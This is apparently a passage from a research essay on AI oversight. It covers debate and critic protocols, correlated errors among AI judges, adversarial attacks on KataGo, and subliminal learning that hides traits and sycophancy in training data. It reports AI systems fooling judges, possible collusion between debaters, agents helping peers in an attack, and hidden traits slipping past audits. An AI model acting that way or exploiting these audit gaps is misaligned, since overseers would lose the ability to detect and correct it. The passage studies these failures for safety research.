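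In early runs of the procedure, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time, even when the solution was right, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Listeners in the persuasion experiments similarly changed their views more when they heard more claims. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but a short limit can also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

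### Can games predict real oversight?

The Mafia games are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because villagers don't have a developer's logs or the ability to run repeated tests. But Engels and colleagues instructed their models to lie, and a system that has learned to deceive during training may be harder to detect. Most of the lie detectors tested on secrets that models had been trained to keep did worse on this kind of deception.

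Practical experience is also scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight protocol in production. Companies may have used one without saying so, but outsiders would have no record of how well it worked.

The usual reply is that games provide ground truth, which real deployments often lack. Engels and colleagues accept that their games are simplified and want others to apply the method to more realistic tasks. The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is somewhat more realistic, because its model learned to fool the judge without anyone telling it to, but it still used maths problems with answers that a computer could check.

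The numerical estimates are harder to defend than the use of games. In a single game, a 13.5% chance corresponds to a rating gap of about 320 points. If the true gap were 100 points larger, the chance would be 8%, and if it were 100 points smaller, 22%. Extending a fitted line well past the data can easily turn a slight error in its slope into a difference of that size. If either side reached a plateau, the error could be much larger.

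Nobody has rated a human supervisor on the same scale, either. The measure of general ability depends on which answers users prefer, so a model might gain points by flattering users. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect this.

These problems mostly don't affect the comparison of slopes, because it rests on games the models actually played. Over the range tested, better liars in Mafia gained an advantage over the villagers, but better debaters gained none over the judge. It is unknown whether this pattern continues for models far beyond that range, and the models in the experiment are weak by current standards.

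### Assistants that make the same mistakes

A person who uses one AI system to check another needs the two to make different mistakes. Suppose a critic misses 20% of wrong answers. If a second critic also misses 20%, independently of the first, only 4% go undetected. But if the second misses 80% of the wrong answers that the first missed, 16% get past both, which is little better than the 20% that get past the first alone.

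Models seem to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs agreed more often if both models were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

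Some of this similarity may be harmless. A few wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may choose those for good reasons. But the trend complicates efforts to close a capability gap with stronger assistants, since the strongest assistant available may also be the most likely to share the system's blind spots.

An opponent of equal ability protects better against lies than against mistakes. If a system knows the truth and says something else, a critic with the same knowledge is well placed to object. If it sincerely defends a wrong answer, a copy of it will probably believe the answer too. In the misleading arguments that training on human approval produced, the model may not have known that it was wrong, so such an opponent would offer less protection against them.

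Using different models is the obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels made up of different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Judges in a correct minority on those uniform panels gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The opposite was true in the mixed panels. But the mixed panels also had stronger judges with different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

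Groups of human judges gained most when they voted without discussion. Their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards, and to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Voting among AI judges brought no clear gain, and neither did increasing a panel from three judges to seven.

A critic might also withhold the truth. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters could collaborate to deceive the judge, and their experiment assumes that the debaters don't. Kenton and colleagues' reward discourages collusion, because the critic loses whatever the solver gains. But that works only while each system puts its own score ahead of helping the other. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own chances of success to help their peers.

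## Alien failures for comparison: a flaw in superhuman Go programs and traits hidden in number lists

People also flatter, lie and cheat, so experiments on these behaviors can't show whether an alien failure would be harder to catch. Researchers have studied in detail two failures that no person would show. One occurs in a program that plays Go far better than anyone alive, and the other in small language models with no special abilities.

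### A trap that amateurs would avoid

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for practice and analysis since 2019.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to beat the superhuman Go program KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo form a closed ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

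Wang and colleagues found this trap with an automated search. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could look up how KataGo would respond to any position, but it had no access to KataGo's weights. The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick and ran the search again, and the new adversary found the ring. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or roughly six years on a single graphics processor.

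KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move. At about 4,000 positions, it is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary beat it in 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. This is good evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular flaw, because a program that was better at Go than KataGo would beat amateurs too.

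Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trap from records of the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before, probably because it hardly ever comes up in ordinary games. If such a ring appeared in one ordinary game in a million, someone who watched 100,000 games would have about a 90% chance of never seeing one. Carlsmith's point that alien motives may stay harmless in the cases that matter is less comforting when an adversary is searching for the most damaging inputs.

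### Repairs that did not last

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including the ring in the starting positions of 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, it started winning again, so testing only the original attack would have made the repair look successful.

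Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more repairs. One repair consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. The table shows how well attackers did after each repair, but its rows are not directly comparable because they use different amounts of search.

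| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on examples of the ring | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, with more such training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with examples of both attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
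| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the attacker uses them to revive a group that was already lost. The other repair used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, but the resulting program also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays a copy of itself may never meet an opponent that tests its blind spots.

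To a person, the different rings look like the same trap, and a novice who has been told about it can easily defend against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on but didn't learn the general idea. Still, when KataGo searched deeply, attackers usually won less often after the repairs than before. Versions later than May 2024 may be better defended.

So people can know exactly what a failure is, and see it immediately when it happens, without being able to remove it.

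### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw away any reply that contained anything other than numbers. Then they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model that had been told nothing about owls, on the remaining lists.

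*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before its training. With the same method, a student could also pick up misbehaviour from the teacher's numbers when the teacher had been trained to misbehave in many ways, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

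Gisler and colleagues found that the effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. They had a teacher model that favored dolphins paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes, and an AI judge rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the results chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and it was not clear for owls.

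The teacher and student are copies of the same model, which in this experiment was the small GPT-4.1 nano. The trait passes unseen even though the teacher isn't trying to hide it. An alien failure can therefore be completely illegible without any capability gap.

### Why the two models must start out alike

In the original experiments, the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A toy example shows why that might happen.

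Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, *u* and *v*, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is *u*, and the number it writes is 3*u* + *v*. Researchers create a teacher by raising *u* to 1, so the teacher writes 3. They then train a copy of the original model, the student, to write 3 as well. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the number, so *u* rises three times as fast as *v*. The student reaches 3 when *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.3. It then likes owls almost as much as the teacher does, though owls never appeared in its training.

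A student with different wiring might write −3*u* + *v* instead. Training it to write 3 changes *u* to −0.9, so its preference for owls becomes negative. The number 3 is connected with owls only through the model's wiring, so a person looking at it learns nothing.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out a general version of this argument. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let *J* describe how much each weight affects the outputs used for training. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If training penalises the squared difference, the student's first step is in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*, and its overlap with the teacher's change is:

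> *d* · (*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so a small first step moves the student either towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the training data are about. The result shows that a trait can pass between the models, but not how strongly. Madl also found that a preference for a single word can pass even between models with different starting weights, because the teacher also makes related words more likely.

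Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers depends on meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for example, because people say that cats have nine lives. If so, adding a little noise to the model's weights should weaken the effect. But when they added the same random noise to the teacher and the student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. This suggests that the links are mostly accidents of the model's weights, though they tried only one version of the test.

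Researchers still disagree about what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed push added to the model's internal activity. Hadley and Gultepe found this when they created the teacher with such a push, but not when they told the teacher what to love.

### How solid the effect is

The most sceptical replication is *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student named wolves in 98% of its answers when its instructions began as they had in training, but in only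 13% without such instructions. The model's normal rate was about 9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait. Their conclusion may not apply to OpenAI's models, which showed the effect most reliably in the original work, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Nief and colleagues also saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1, but in another replication, Hadley and Gultepe got a version of the same model to name the target animal almost every time.

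In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with many kinds of material besides number lists, including lists of names, colours and minerals, and summaries of news stories. Its strength varied widely. A love of whales passed through the summaries almost perfectly, but a love of giraffes didn't pass through at all.

It is less certain that the student acquires a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The student often seems to pick up the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. For the colour crimson, though, the teacher's attitude made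 a large difference.

### Looking for the owl

The lists look like any other lists of numbers. In an example from Hadley and Gultepe, a model told to love owls continued a sequence with 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857. Cloud and colleagues gave such data to AI judges and put many examples into a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait.

Hadley and Gultepe then examined the model's internal activity as it read the numbers and found no sign of the animal. They did find a faint signal in the gradients (the changes that training on the numbers would make to the model), but only for teachers they had created with a steering vector. They recognised it because they already knew what each animal's signal should look like, and write that they would probably have missed it otherwise.

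Removing the responsible data is also difficult. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, describe "divergence tokens", the places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Hiding these tokens, about 10% of the data, from the student was usually the most effective remedy, but finding them requires other teachers for comparison. Weckbecker and colleagues also tried methods that estimate how much each piece of data contributed to the trait. These worked well for some animals and models but poorly for others, and they require someone to name the trait first.

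Egan and colleagues have a more promising method that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. The same teacher produces several kinds of data, and researchers train a separate copy of the original model on each. A skill such as summarising changes some copies much more than others, while the trait should change all of them in much the same way. The researchers find the most consistent change and exaggerate it. When they exaggerated it by the right amount, the model mentioned the hidden animal even in answers to unrelated questions.

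But the method always picks out some change, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret it. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model with animals they had planted, and counted mentions of those animals. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have a harder time. Amjith and colleagues read the trait more directly, by working out which words a student's changed weights favour, and identified it in nearly every student. Both methods examine the student after training, when it has already picked up the trait.

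### What each discovery depended on

These cases suggest that how far an AI surpasses people in skill is a poor guide to how hard its failures are to catch. KataGo is far better at Go than the people who watch it, but anyone who knows the rules can see that it lost. The number lists involve no superhuman skill, yet an expert could study every number in them without detecting the hidden preference for owls.

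To find KataGo's flaw, Wang and colleagues needed a copy of the program, a lot of computing power and a reliable score. The rules of Go determine who won, so they could use wins and losses to guide the search without any idea of what the flaw would be, though familiarity with the failure would have saved them some work.

Cloud and colleagues had no such score, but they had planted the trait, so they knew what to ask about and could measure it easily. If a student chose owls 10% of the time before training and 58% afterwards, 20 answers would typically include two owls before and about twelve after. Someone who had only the student and its training data would have no more reason to ask about owls than about trees or politicians.

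A broad survey might still have found the preference. Asking about 1,000 possible traits 20 times each would take 20,000 answers before training and 20,000 after, which is easy to automate. But it would find only the traits somebody thought to include, and only if the model showed them during the survey. The wolf-loving student would have looked nearly normal without the right instructions. Even if the survey found a strange preference, it wouldn't show where the preference came from. Hardly anyone would suspect a list of random numbers, so probably nobody would have measured the effect without planting a trait first.

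Familiarity with a vice helps people design tests for it. Cheng and colleagues knew what flattery is, so they knew to compare how often models and people approve of a user's conduct. Testers who know about cheating can think to set impossible tasks. Familiar and alien failures may become equally hard to catch for someone inspecting a single act, since a perfect imitation gives her nothing to go on either way. Equal difficulty is much less plausible for someone designing a check across many acts, because she has to decide what to count.

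But someone still has to test for familiar vices. People have known about flattery since ancient times, yet OpenAI had no test for it when it released its flattering model update in April 2025.

An AI can also acquire a familiar vice in an alien way. Madl created a teacher model that agreed with users' false statements, then hid words marking agreement or correction from the student model's training. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and none of Madl's four audits detected the transfer. Someone who relied on inspecting the training data could easily have missed the sycophancy, though testing the student's behaviour for it could have found it.

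The kind of automated search that beat KataGo could also help find familiar vices. A program could try thousands of conversations to find ones in which a model flatters the user. But it would need a judge to score the flattery, and it would find only flattery the judge could recognise.

### Whether familiarity makes people careless

Familiarity with a vice could also make people worse at catching it. Someone who thinks she knows flattery may stop looking when she sees none of the usual signs, whereas an obviously strange system might keep her on guard. Suppose a checker who knows the vice catches 40% of the cases she examines but feels confident enough to examine only a quarter of them. She catches 10% overall, fewer than a warier colleague who examines every case and catches 15%.

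The evidence for this worry is indirect. In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people overrated their own ability and moved away from a detector's most confident verdicts. This shows overconfidence about a familiar vice, but the experiment didn't include an unfamiliar failure for comparison. Other results count against the worry. The evaluators who approved more wrong answers after RLHF spent at least as long checking as before, so they hadn't become lazier. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to sway than other people, which suggests that experience can make people more cautious.

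A clean result on a test for a known failure can give people false confidence. KataGo's repaired versions looked safe against the attack their developers knew about, but a slightly different ring of stones beat them. Madl likewise warns that an audit gives false assurance when people use it on a kind of transfer it can't detect. Neither example shows how watchful people are.

Strange failures don't reliably make people watchful either, because people have to notice them first. KataGo's users had no reason to worry about rings of stones before 2022, and the number lists generated by a model with a preference for owls look ordinary.

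In a direct test, researchers would give two groups of people the same AI answers to check. They would tell one group that the system has human vices such as flattery, and the other that it may fail in ways nobody can predict. Some answers would contain skilful flattery, some would contain strange errors, and the rest would be sound. If familiarity makes people careless, the first group should spend less time checking and miss more of the strange errors, and perhaps more of the flattery.
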